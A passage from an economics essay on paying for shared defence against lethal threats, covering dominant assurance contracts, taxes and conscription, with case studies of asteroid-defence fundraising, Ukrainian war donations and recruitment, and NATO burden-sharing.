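A group that gets only one attempt at defending itself may not want to rely on its members' goodwill. Before the threat arrives, it can instead change what people risk by contributing or what they lose by refusing. It can do this with their consent, through contracts, or by force, through taxes and conscription.

### Assurance contracts

An assurance contract is a binding agreement with a money-back guarantee, so people pay only if enough of them sign to meet a target. The economist Earl Brubaker recommended something similar for public goods in 1975.

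Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, imagines a mayor who promises that work on a dike will start only if enough residents come to the town hall to help. Like any guarantee, this removes the fear of wasted effort but not greed, the temptation to leave the work to others. If the mayor instead promises to start only if everyone comes, greed disappears too. But a resident who doubts that all the others will come still has a reason to stay at home, because walking to the town hall takes effort.

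To overcome these doubts, Tabarrok proposed a dominant assurance contract, which also pays signers a bonus if the target is missed. The name comes from game theory, where a choice is dominant if it is best whatever other people do.

Suppose a builder will pave a village street for $90, and the paved street is worth $15 to each of ten villagers. Signing the contract takes $1 worth of trouble. If all ten must sign and pay $9 each, a villager who signs gains $5 if the others all sign too, but loses $1 if any of them doesn't. A $2 bonus turns that loss into a gain of $1, so he should sign whatever the others do. The table compares this contract with two others.

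| Contract | Enough others sign without him | His signature decides | Too few others sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten must sign, refund only | Cannot happen | Sign: $5; refuse: $0 | Sign: −$1; refuse: $0 |
| All ten must sign, $2 bonus | Cannot happen | Sign: $5; refuse: $0 | Sign: $1; refuse: $0 |
| Nine must sign at $10 each, $2 bonus | Sign: $4; refuse: $15 | Sign: $4; refuse: $0 | Sign: $1; refuse: $0 |

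The last row shows the main objection to these contracts. The bonus removes fear, but greed remains unless everyone is required to sign. If nine signatures are enough, a villager who expects the other nine to sign is better off refusing and using the street for free. In Tabarrok's own analysis, if people do not choose at random and the price is below what the good is worth to them, exactly the required number sign and the rest free-ride.

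That would still be a great improvement for a group facing death. Without a contract, Sally's group of 101 could get stuck with 30 contributors when it needed 51. With a bonus that people could spend, any of the other 71 would gain by signing until the contract had its 51 signatures. But the bonus does little to settle who the 51 should be. In the equilibrium where everyone signs with the same probability, failure is so unlikely that a $200 bonus is worth about two cents to Sally, compared with the $1,000 she would pay.

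### Why not require every signature?

In *The Machinery of Freedom*, Friedman (1989) describes a contract to build a dam that takes effect only if every farmer in the valley signs. Rice farmers may welcome the occasional flood, so the organiser has to leave them out. Wheat farmers then pretend to grow rice to avoid paying. If the organiser believes them, he may not raise enough money, and if he wrongly includes a real rice farmer, the contract fails. Friedman thought such a contract virtually impossible for a country of 200 million people, since one secret supporter of a foreign power could block it.

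Bonuses may make hold-outs less of a problem. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports an experiment in which bonuses helped buyers assemble assets that belonged to different owners. But if the threat is lethal, an organiser may not be able to enforce a rule that everyone must sign. Suppose the defence needs only 51 contributors, the contract requires all 101 people to sign, and everyone but Sally has signed when time runs out. Returning the money would kill everyone, including the organiser, who would surely build the defence anyway. Sally can foresee this and refuse to sign. The organiser could prevent this by giving the money to someone who must return it if even one signature is missing, but then one person's illness or stubbornness could needlessly kill the whole group.

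Organisers also have to set a price without knowing what the good is worth to each person. In one of Tabarrok's examples, people's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the most profitable contract succeeds only half the time. When values are closer together, the success rate can be above 99%. A lethal threat should be more like the second case, because almost everyone who believes in it values survival far above the price.

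The blog post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that when it is uncertain how much each person values the good, the organiser's profit grows only with the square root of group size. In Tabarrok's model, the organiser's expected income depends on the chance that exactly the required number sign, which shrinks as the group grows. If values are spread evenly, an organiser could expect to collect about 4% of the good's total worth to a group of 100, and about 0.4% for a group of 10,000. This seriously limits most large projects, but matters less for a defence that costs a tiny fraction of what people would pay to survive.

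### Bonuses in the laboratory

Supporters of dominant assurance contracts sometimes say that these contracts cut the failure rate from 60% to 40%. Those figures match an experiment by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*. Students in groups of ten had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project worth between 20 and 100 to each of them. Each student knew only their own value. They could see every contribution as it came in, and nobody could take one back.

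| Rule | Projects that failed | Average shortfall of failed projects | Average raised after one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 56.5% | 86 | 164 |
| Refund plus a 20% bonus | 39.5% | 29 | 165 |
| Refund plus a 20% bonus on first-minute contributions only | 33.0% | 50 | 234 |

*Better Crowdfunding* (Marginal Revolution, 2021), Tabarrok's own summary of this research, gives the success rate without bonuses as about 30%, but the paper reports 43.5%. The difference between the two bonus rules could be due to chance.

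A one in three chance of failure would be terrible for a defence against certain death, but we can infer little from these rates about what people would do to save their lives, because an average student gained only about twice what a fair share cost. The timing of the contributions is more informative. When the bonus was available throughout, students often waited until the last few seconds, and many groups then fell just short. When it was available only in the first minute, groups usually reached a point about halfway through when one person could profitably have completed the project alone. A group with a real deadline would be much safer if it reached that point early.

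### Refunds that arrive in time

Refunds and bonuses have no value to people who die before they can spend them. Let *F* be the bonus, and let φ again be the value of a dollar in a failed group as a share of its value to a survivor. Without a contract, Sally should contribute if π*V* ≥ (*q* + π + φ*r*)*c*, where *r* is the chance that the group fails even if she pays. With a contract, she should sign if

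π*V* + φ*rF* ≥ (*q* + π)*c*.

The refund removes φ*rc* from the cost of signing, and the bonus adds φ*rF* to the benefit. If the contract closes on the last evening, φ is close to zero, so both are worth almost nothing. She had no use for the money, so she does not need the refund, but the bonus no longer gives her a reason to sign.

An earlier deadline restores the value of both. Suppose an asteroid is due in 30 years and a mission takes ten years to prepare. Any useful contract must close at least ten years before the impact, which leaves plenty of time to spend a refund. In the example where each of the others contributes with a probability of 0.3, Sally would then keep her $1,000 if there were no contract, but she would sign one that promised a refund.

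The organiser could also close the first contract after five years and try again if it failed. Tabarrok points out that a failed contract shows who was willing to sign, though he leaves open whether the organiser could use this to design a better one. People who expect the organiser to charge willing signers more next time would have a reason not to sign the first contract.

A second attempt also means that missing the first deadline is no longer fatal. Suppose Sally's group gets two attempts, each needing 51 signatures at $1,000. If the first fails, the second will almost certainly save her. She is then only about $1,800 worse off than if others had paid for the defence the first time, counting what she might pay and the small risk of death. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, people therefore sign so rarely that the first contract has only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of success.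 A $200 bonus raises that chance to about 23%, because people now expect to be alive to spend the money.

The first contract does much better if people doubt that the last one will succeed. If the last attempt had only a 90% chance of success, missing the first deadline would be as bad for Sally as losing about $1 million. The first contract would then fail only about once in 700 times, even without a bonus. So an early deadline is a useful safeguard unless everyone assumes that a later attempt will succeed.

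Someone also has to fund the bonuses. If an appeal for ten million contributions of $100 closed with nine million signatures, a 20% bonus would cost $180 million, which would then be unavailable for the next attempt.

### Taxes

A tax adds a penalty for not paying. Let *e* be the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Even if the government can collect fines only after the danger has passed, and money is useless to people who are about to die, Sally should pay if

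π*V* ≥ (*q* + π)*c* − *qe*.

When she thought each of the others was 70% likely to contribute, she had a selfish reason to keep her $1,000. An expected penalty of about $870 would outweigh it. If the government catches one evader in ten, a fine of $8,700 is enough. The fine works even though she would escape it by dying, because greed tempts her only if she expects others to save her, and then she also expects to be alive to be fined. If people can enjoy their money before they die, however, they may keep it for fear that the defence will fail, and the government must be able to punish them before then.

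A tax also makes it easier to keep a margin of safety, because taxpayers owe the full amount even if the group collects more than it needs.

People may vote for a tax that they would not pay voluntarily, because voting against it saves them money only if it also stops everyone else from paying. In the world of eight billion people, Sally had no selfish reason to give $2.50 to a $10 billion defence when she thought that anywhere from 40% to 60% of people would contribute. Suppose a world government instead proposes to tax everyone $1.25. If her vote decides the result, voting for the tax costs her $1.25 and raises her chance of survival from about one half to almost certainty, which is worth about $5 million to her. If her vote does not decide the result, she pays the same whichever way she votes.

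In *National Defense and the Public-Goods Problem*, Hummel and Lavoie (1994) describe informally polling classrooms of Americans about taxes. Very few people raised their hands when asked whether they would pay in full if there were no penalty for not paying, but nearly everyone did when asked whether taxes were necessary or just. Hummel and Lavoie say they repeated this many times but give no numbers, and people may answer differently in front of their classmates. The two answers are compatible, since someone can want everyone to pay without wanting to pay alone.

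People may also want to combine taxes with donations. *Collective Choice and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* models a vote on an income tax to fund a public good and on whether to allow private contributions as well. In the model, a majority always favours allowing them, even though this may reduce the total amount provided. Such a reduction could be disastrous for a defence that is useless unless complete, though it might do little harm to a park.

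### Conscription

Fighting can cost a person her life, so conscription is harder to enforce than a tax. Suppose that serving carries a probability *k* of death. The cost of contributing is then *kV*, and the certain-death condition becomes

π/(*q* + π) ≥ *k*.

If Sally has a 10% risk of dying in service, she should volunteer only if there is at least a 10% chance that a successful defence would have failed without her. In an army of a million, no selfish person could reasonably believe that. To make her serve, the government would need to impose an expected penalty as bad for her as a 10% risk of death, which she values at about $1 million. Few people could pay such a fine, which helps explain why governments threaten to imprison people who refuse to serve.

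Friedman opposed the draft and thought it was normally better to pay volunteers out of taxes. But he thought a draft could be justified if a vicious totalitarian government was about to invade and the army needed so many people, at such high risk, that there were not enough patriots and adventurers to fill it. Everyone else would rather stay at home, whatever the others did. The government could offer soldiers very high pay, funded by taxes so heavy that anyone who refused to serve would starve, but Friedman saw no real difference between that and a draft. He would prefer temporary slavery under his own government to permanent slavery under another. He also warned that a government with the power to conscript is much more likely to use it when it should not.

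### The case for the state and its critics

The classic argument for compulsion comes from Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes argued that people with no common power over them cannot rely on one another's promises, because whoever keeps a promise first cannot be sure the other will keep his. He thought they could solve this problem by letting a sovereign use everyone's strength to keep the peace and defend them against foreign enemies. Hobbes allowed a frightened man to send a substitute to war, but thought everyone was obliged to fight if the country needed all who could bear arms.

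Later economists based the argument on free-riding instead of broken promises. Samuelson concluded that "no decentralized pricing system" could provide the right amount of a public good. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) cites this conclusion and presents refund bonuses as a challenge to it. Battaglini and Palfrey's results support Samuelson's conclusion for very large groups.

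Friedman wanted to abolish the state, but he called national defence "the hard problem" because an anti-missile system cannot protect only the people who paid for it. Around 1970, he estimated that a minimal defence would cost the United States $20 billion to $40 billion a year and be worth about ten times as much. He hoped this margin would make voluntary funding easier, and suggested raising money through charity, the sale of passports and the sense of obligation that makes people tip. But Americans' tips then came to only about $2 billion a year. Friedman thought voluntarily funded defence might be possible, but if it was not, he would keep the taxes, because he "would rather pay them to Washington than to Moscow". In Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), Tabarrok suggests that contracts could pay for bridges and ramparts but that fleets and armies may need different institutions.

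The historian Jeffrey Rogers Hummel objects that the usual argument confuses defending people with defending their state. Hummel (1990) observes in *National Goods Versus Public Goods* that people in a society without a state might still need protection from foreign states, although they would have no state of their own to protect. Hummel and Lavoie add that governments at war often conscript, tax and silence the people they claim to defend. Any war between two states therefore involves at least four parties, the two governments and the two peoples, whose interests may differ.

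This distinction matters most when defeat would mean a change of rulers, because people might then reasonably prefer surrender to a long war. It matters much less when defeat means that everyone dies, since a government can't survive an asteroid that kills all its subjects. But officials could still exaggerate a threat to gain power, or build themselves a shelter and neglect everyone else.

Hummel and Lavoie also argue that controlling a government is itself a public good. If Sally campaigns to make her government build a better defence, everyone benefits whether or not they helped. Small groups with a lot to gain, such as arms manufacturers, find it easier to organise than the general public, so the government may serve them instead. Creating a government raises the same problem. If people are too selfish to pay for their own defence, it is hard to see why they would work to set up a state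 that forces them to pay.

This is a good objection to the idea that a state simply removes free-riding. But influencing a government takes much less from each person than paying for a defence. Sally may be willing to spend an hour voting out of a sense of duty, even if she would not give $1,000 for the same reason. An existing tax system can also raise money to meet a new threat without anyone having to create a state again. The objection is more serious for a threat to the whole world, because there is no world government to collect the tax.

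Hummel and Lavoie think people often overcome free-riding because they believe in a cause. The Minutemen who fought the British at Concord in 1775 could not charge everyone who benefited, and neither could the campaigners who helped end slavery. Hummel and Lavoie argue that if everyone were as selfish as the theory of free-riding assumes, such movements could never have succeeded, and most people would steal whenever they could get away with it.

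They are right that narrow self-interest can't explain these cases. But the examples are successes, and people are less likely to remember the causes that attracted too few supporters. The campaign against slavery also took generations. A belief might inspire millions of people to pay for a defence, but they would have to adopt that belief before the deadline.

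## What people have paid for shared defences

There are no good records of a large group raising money to defend against a threat that was certain to kill all its members. The closest cases with figures are asteroid defence, Ukraine's resistance to Russia since the full-scale invasion of 2022, and NATO.

| Defence | Would failure kill everyone? | How many must contribute? | Can people escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
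| Asteroid defence | Only if the asteroid were one of the largest and rarest | One rich government, or millions of small donors | From a small asteroid, by leaving the area |
| Ukraine | No, though it could kill a great many people | Hundreds of thousands of soldiers, plus taxpayers, donors and foreign governments | Some can leave the country or hide from recruiters |
| NATO | Only in a large nuclear war | Perhaps one large ally to deter an attack, but several to hold territory | Distant allies are safer from invasion, but not from nuclear war |

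In all three cases, most people who kept their money or stayed at home would probably survive if the defence failed. They therefore have the ordinary reasons to fear that their contribution would be wasted, and they are also tempted to leave the work to others.

### Private money for asteroid defence

In 2012 the B612 Foundation, a Californian non-profit run by the former astronaut Ed Lu, announced that it would use private donations to build Sentinel, a $450 million space telescope to search for dangerous asteroids. According to Scientific American's *Private-Sector Plan to Spot Earth-Threatening Asteroids Struggles to Launch*, the foundation aimed to raise $30 million to $40 million a year but received only about $1.2 million in 2012 and $1.6 million in 2013. SpaceNews reported that the foundation spent most of this on running costs and had less than $1 million in assets at the end of 2013.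 *Preventing Armageddon*, a 2015 radio report by Goldstein, put the total raised at about $10 million, which may include later gifts or pledges. Even that was only about 2% of the telescope's cost, and Sentinel was never launched.

A 2015 crowdfunding campaign had a much smaller target and still missed it. The Emergency Asteroid Defence Project's *Help Defend Earth Against Asteroid Threats* asked for $200,000 to study the design of a spacecraft that could break up an asteroid at a few days' notice. It raised $8,834 from 187 people, about 4% of the goal. The rewards on offer included key rings and pieces of meteorite, but donors claimed only 99, so nearly half must have given without taking one.

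Tabarrok announced his contribution in Marginal Revolution's *Planetary Defense is a Public Good*. He expected the campaign to fail because too many people would free-ride, but hoped it would attract some attention. CleanTechnica's *You're Scared Of The Wrong Things. So Says Søren Ekelund* reports that the project's co-founder had also suspected crowdfunding would raise almost nothing.

They were right about the result, but free-riding may not be the only reason for it. Donors had no guarantee of getting their money back if the campaign missed its goal. They also had to trust a new organisation to design a spacecraft to carry a nuclear bomb that somebody else would have to supply.

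People gave far more to a telescope that offered them something in return. Scientific American's *Crowdfunding Raises $1 Million for Asteroid Miners' Public Space Telescope* describes a 2013 campaign in which the company Planetary Resources raised $1 million from more than 11,000 people. The company promised that its telescope would hunt for asteroids and photograph objects its supporters chose. Only people who paid would get these pictures. But the campaign also ran on Kickstarter, which charges backers only if a project reaches its goal, so the rewards, this guarantee or both could explain its success.

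B612 and NASA may also have been waiting for each other. NASA had hoped that Sentinel would supplement its own search for asteroids, and some scientists feared that Sentinel would make NASA less likely to fund a rival telescope called NEOCam. B612's spokeswoman told SpaceNews that the foundation had announced Sentinel only because nobody else was solving the problem, and that it would fully support anyone else who built such a telescope. One telescope would serve both organisations, so their position resembled the game of chicken. In August 2015, NASA ended its agreement with B612 because the foundation had missed its milestones. NASA later developed NEOCam itself as NEO Surveyor.

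### Public money and the 2025 alarm

Taxpayers now provide far more than donors ever did. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) lists $296.7 million for planetary defence in the 2024 financial year and requests $304.2 million for 2026, including $266.3 million for the NEO Surveyor telescope. Congress raised the telescope's share to $300 million (Kiraly, *You just saved NASA's budget*, 2026). For 2027, a House committee has proposed at least $283.7 million (SpacePolicyOnline, *House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*).

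Goldstein had asked Tabarrok why everybody couldn't just chip in a dollar. Americans now do roughly that through their taxes, since the $300 million for NEO Surveyor comes to slightly less than a dollar each.

The low risk of an impact could explain the lack of donations even if nobody was free-riding. Asteroids more than a kilometre across hit the Earth about once every 700,000 years, according to Scientific American. If such an impact would kill everyone and Sally values her survival at $10 million, removing the danger completely would be worth about $14 a year to her. By 2015, astronomers had found about 90% of these asteroids and knew of none due to hit the Earth any time soon. Removing the rest of the danger would therefore be worth only about $1.40 a year to her, which is the most she should give even if her payment were certain to be decisive.

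But $1.40 is more than the telescope costs each American per year. On these rough figures, a selfish taxpayer should support funding the telescope through taxes but not donate to it, because a donation would almost certainly change nothing. Low risk can therefore explain why people don't give much to asteroid defence, while free-riding helps explain why they pay for it through taxes rather than donations. The comparison isn't conclusive, since a telescope cannot deflect an asteroid, and members of Congress may support NASA for the sake of science or jobs.

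Asking a government to pay is also easier than paying. Kiraly reports that people sent Congress nearly 85,000 messages during a campaign against cuts to NASA in 2025. The campaign concerned space science in general, so it is weak evidence of how many of them worried about asteroids. Still, it shows that many people will spend a few minutes on a cause even when they would share its benefits without helping.

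A more immediate danger appeared in January 2025, when astronomers calculated that 2024 YR4, an asteroid large enough to destroy a city, had more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. According to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026), this led the International Asteroid Warning Network to send its first formal warning to the UN's space office, under a procedure that had existed for more than ten years. Further observations ruled out an impact on the Earth.

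The alarm tested the warning system, but there is little sign that it increased spending. That May, NASA requested only 2.5% more for planetary defence than in its 2024 budget. It also proposed cutting planetary science as a whole by almost a third, so the alarm may have helped to protect asteroid defence from cuts. However, NASA was already building the NEO Surveyor telescope, which would have been a reason to keep funding asteroid defence even without the alarm. NASA plans for planetary defence spending to fall to $81 million in 2028, when the telescope will need much less money.

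### Gifts to Ukraine's armed forces

Ukrainians have given voluntarily on a much larger scale. Monobank, a Ukrainian online bank, lets anyone open a collection for others to pay into. *Sternenko Tops Fundraising Ranking via monobank* reports that these collections raised more than 143 billion hryvnias (UAH), roughly $3.5 billion, between the invasion and August 2026. About 15 million people gave at least once, and the average gift was UAH 390, or about $9 at the exchange rate in late 2026. Not all of the money went to the armed forces, as some paid for medicine and evacuation.

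Ukraine's central bank has a separate account for defence donations, and its figures show a different pattern. The table combines the monobank figures with those in the National Bank of Ukraine's *In 2025, Over UAH 88 Billion Transferred for Needs of Defense*.

| Period | Raised through monobank (UAH billion) | Received in the central bank's account (UAH billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | 39.6 | About 34 |
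| 2024 | 45.0 | Nearly 16 |
| 2025 | 34.5 | Nearly 97 |
| January to August 2026 | 24.4 | Not yet reported in the same form |

Large transfers from Denmark, France and Lithuania caused most of the 2025 increase in the central bank's figures. Almost UAH 125 billion of the roughly UAH 147 billion in the account came from abroad. *Most donations to support Ukrainian forces in 2025 came from three countries*, by the news agency Ukrinform, reports that the bank told the agency the account includes money from those countries' governments. The monobank figures are therefore a better guide to what ordinary people gave.

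Gifts have paid for only a small part of the war. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated Ukraine's military spending in 2024 at about $65 billion, or 34% of its economic output. Monobank collections that year came to about $1.1 billion. Opendatabot's *28% more donations were collected by the three largest funds in 2024* (2025) counts another UAH 24.1 billion, or about $600 million, some of it from abroad. Together, these gifts equalled less than 3% of military spending.

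Taxes, borrowing and foreign aid covered the rest. The Kiel Institute, a German research organisation, counted about €267 billion in foreign aid of all kinds in the first three years of the war, more than a hundred times what monobank users gave in that period. Europe has gradually become the main source of this aid, according to *Кто больше помогает Украине* (Черненко, 2026), a regional Ukrainian news article.

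The average monobank donor has given about 24 times. If the incentive to free-ride were all that mattered, we would expect almost no gifts, because a gift of $9 has practically no chance of deciding a war that costs $65 billion a year, and the army protects people who give nothing.

The way Ukrainians raise money may help to explain this. Individual volunteers, many of them collecting for a particular unit, raised about 90% of the money, and charities raised the rest. About a million people and organisations have opened collections, raising an average of about UAH 143,000 each, the equivalent of fewer than 400 average gifts. If a collection needs a fixed sum and people decide independently, each gift has up to about a 2% chance of being decisive. A decisive gift only determines whether a unit gets something like a drone or a truck, but the chance of that may seem worth $9. Donors may also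 trust someone they know more than they trust a large charity. The danger and the donors' patriotism were the same for both kinds of fundraiser, so they can't explain why people preferred individuals.

### Has giving fallen as the war went on?

Monobank collections more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2024, fell by almost a quarter in 2025 and then recovered slightly in the first eight months of 2026. The early growth may partly reflect more people discovering the service. Нагорна (2026), in *Чи донатять українці на ЗСУ* ("Do Ukrainians donate to the armed forces?"), cites an annual survey in which the average monthly gift instead fell steadily, from UAH 750 in 2022 to a third less in 2024 and UAH 279 in 2026. Prices rose over those years, so the real fall was larger.

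Funding for routine needs seems to have fallen most. In September 2026 the Prytula Foundation, one of Ukraine's largest military charities, spent about UAH 5 million on everyday aid to units, half as much as in August and about a sixth as much as a year earlier. Requests from units did not fall, according to 24 Канал's *Донаты на повседневные нужды военных сократились* (2026). Yet the foundation delivered a record UAH 440 million of equipment that month, mostly for two large projects.

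A decline in donations need not mean that more people are free-riding. In Razomua.media's *2025*, the charity Come Back Alive says that almost every family now has someone in the armed forces, so people pay for what their own relatives need before they give to a fund. The charity also mentions the state of the economy. Olena Apchel, a volunteer and soldier quoted by Нагорна, says that most soldiers she knows now pool their combat pay and buy equipment themselves. These families and soldiers may be contributing as much as before without appearing in donation figures.

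### From giving money to risking one's life

Tens of thousands of Ukrainians volunteered to fight in the first weeks of the invasion, but by 2026 the army was struggling to find recruits. ABC News' *Ukraine grapples with a shortage of troops at the front* (2026) reports that some units were at half strength. In March 2026 the defence minister said that about two million men were evading service and that about 200,000 soldiers had deserted or left their units without permission. The army had about a million members. Deserters could face up to 12 years in prison.

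In June, Ukraine's government offered infantry soldiers higher pay and a fixed term of service. *Promised discharge, but no trust* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that only about 8,600 people signed the new contracts in four months, because troops doubted that the army would discharge them. Forced recruitment has also caused resentment. Kushnir's *Ukrainians, Riot Police Clash In Latest Fight Over Recruitment Tactics, Military Morale* describes a crowd near Kyiv confronting police over allegations that men were being held and tortured in a private house.

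Understandably, people who will give $9 won't join the infantry, where they would risk their lives. Distrust makes the risk greater, because a soldier who doubts he will be discharged has to allow for serving until the war ends.

Draft evasion is free-riding if a man stays home because he expects others to hold the front. But he may also stay home because he thinks the front will collapse whether or not he fights, or that his commanders will waste his life. The number of evaders doesn't show how many had each of these reasons. An evader will also probably survive a defeat if he stays away from the fighting, and he may be able to leave the country, unlike someone facing a threat that would kill everyone.

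The early volunteers are harder to explain by self-interest, because they faced a high risk of death and each had almost no chance of deciding the war. Patriotism, anger and the sight of neighbours joining up probably all motivated them. Those most willing to fight joined first, so recruitment would have become harder even if nobody's attitude had changed.

### Large and small allies in NATO

In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and the economist Richard Zeckhauser predicted that large members of an alliance would pay a disproportionate share of its costs. Suppose that one ally has ten times as many people as another, and everyone in both countries values protection equally. The large ally will keep adding to its forces until another $1 million of defence is worth just $1 million to its people. At that point, another $1 million of defence is worth only $100,000 to the people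 of the small ally, so the small ally has no reason to add anything.

Real countries also get private benefits from their armies, such as keeping order at home. Olson and Zeckhauser recognised that this would make the shares less unequal. In NATO members' 1964 defence spending, they found that countries with larger economies did tend to spend a larger share of their income on defence.

Later tests gave mixed results. Todd Sandler and John Forbes argued in 1980 that the pattern had weakened since the late 1960s, when NATO began to rely less on the threat of nuclear retaliation and more on conventional forces. A nuclear deterrent can protect every ally at once, but a country's tanks mainly protect the territory where they are stationed. Sandler and Hirofumi Shimizu found the pattern again in data from the 2000s. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer (2015) studied how allies responded to changes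 in American and Soviet spending. They concluded that most of the smaller allies were free-riding, but did not find that the smallest did so the most.

Recent spending only partly supports the theory. In 2025 the United States spent $838 billion on defence, while Canada and the European allies spent $574 billion, according to Airforce Technology. The United States had 52% of the alliance's combined economic output but accounted for 60% of its defence spending, so the share of income it spent on defence was almost 1.4 times that of the other allies.

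However, Euronews (2025) reported that Poland spent an estimated 4.48% of its output, a larger share than the United States, and that the three Baltic states came next. All four have much smaller economies than the United States and border Russia or its ally Belarus. They seem to have spent more because they were in greater danger and because their forces would defend their own land first. Olson and Zeckhauser's theory can treat these reasons as private benefits, but if only the size of the economy mattered, the United States would have spent a larger share than these countries.

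Defence spending by Canada and the European allies rose from 1.40% of their output in 2014 to 1.99% in 2024 and an estimated 2.27% in 2025. In 2025 the allies also promised to reach 5% by 2035, including 3.5% for core military needs, according to NATO's annual report. Poland, Lithuania and Latvia had already reached 3.5% that year, according to CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?* Poland was aiming for 5% in 2026. The Estonian research centre ICDS (2026) projected from NATO's July 2026 figures that Canada and the European allies could spend more than the United States by the end of the decade.

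Several explanations fit this increase. Russia had become more dangerous, and the allies had less reason to count on the United States, whose president openly criticised NATO. If they had been relying on American protection, doubts about it gave them a reason to pay more themselves. They also faced public pressure to meet shared targets. CSIS reports that all the allies with a target had reached 2% by 2025, including those far from Russia. Danger alone does not explain why they all met the same target, so pressure probably played a part. The differences in spending between countries near Russia and those further away are better evidence that danger matters, because all of them had promised to meet that target.

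### Telling the explanations apart

People who pay nothing benefit from all three defences, yet private giving ranged from less than $9,000 for the asteroid campaign to billions of dollars for Ukraine. The temptation to free-ride cannot explain this difference by itself. Ukrainians could see the danger, knew people who were fighting and lived among others who gave. Donors to the asteroid campaign had none of these reasons to give, so comparing the two totals cannot show which reason mattered most.

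Ukraine's army ran short of recruits even though nobody there could doubt that the war was real, so disbelief in the danger is the easiest explanation to rule out. For asteroids, it is hard to tell whether people disbelieve in the danger or think the risk is low, because either view leads them to keep their money.

Patriotism does not explain all the giving either. Novinky's *Češi přispívají na Ukrajinu stále víc* reports that some Czech organisations collecting for Ukraine had record support in 2026. The donors' own country was not under attack. They may have given out of sympathy, or because they thought a Russian victory would eventually endanger them too.

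The figures are least useful for telling whether people held back out of fear or greed. Someone who kept her money because she doubted that Sentinel would reach $450 million looks the same in B612's accounts as someone who expected NASA to pay for a telescope. A fundraiser could learn more by offering a money-back guarantee to a random half of the people it approached. If that half gave more than the rest, at least some people had held back for fear of wasting their money.
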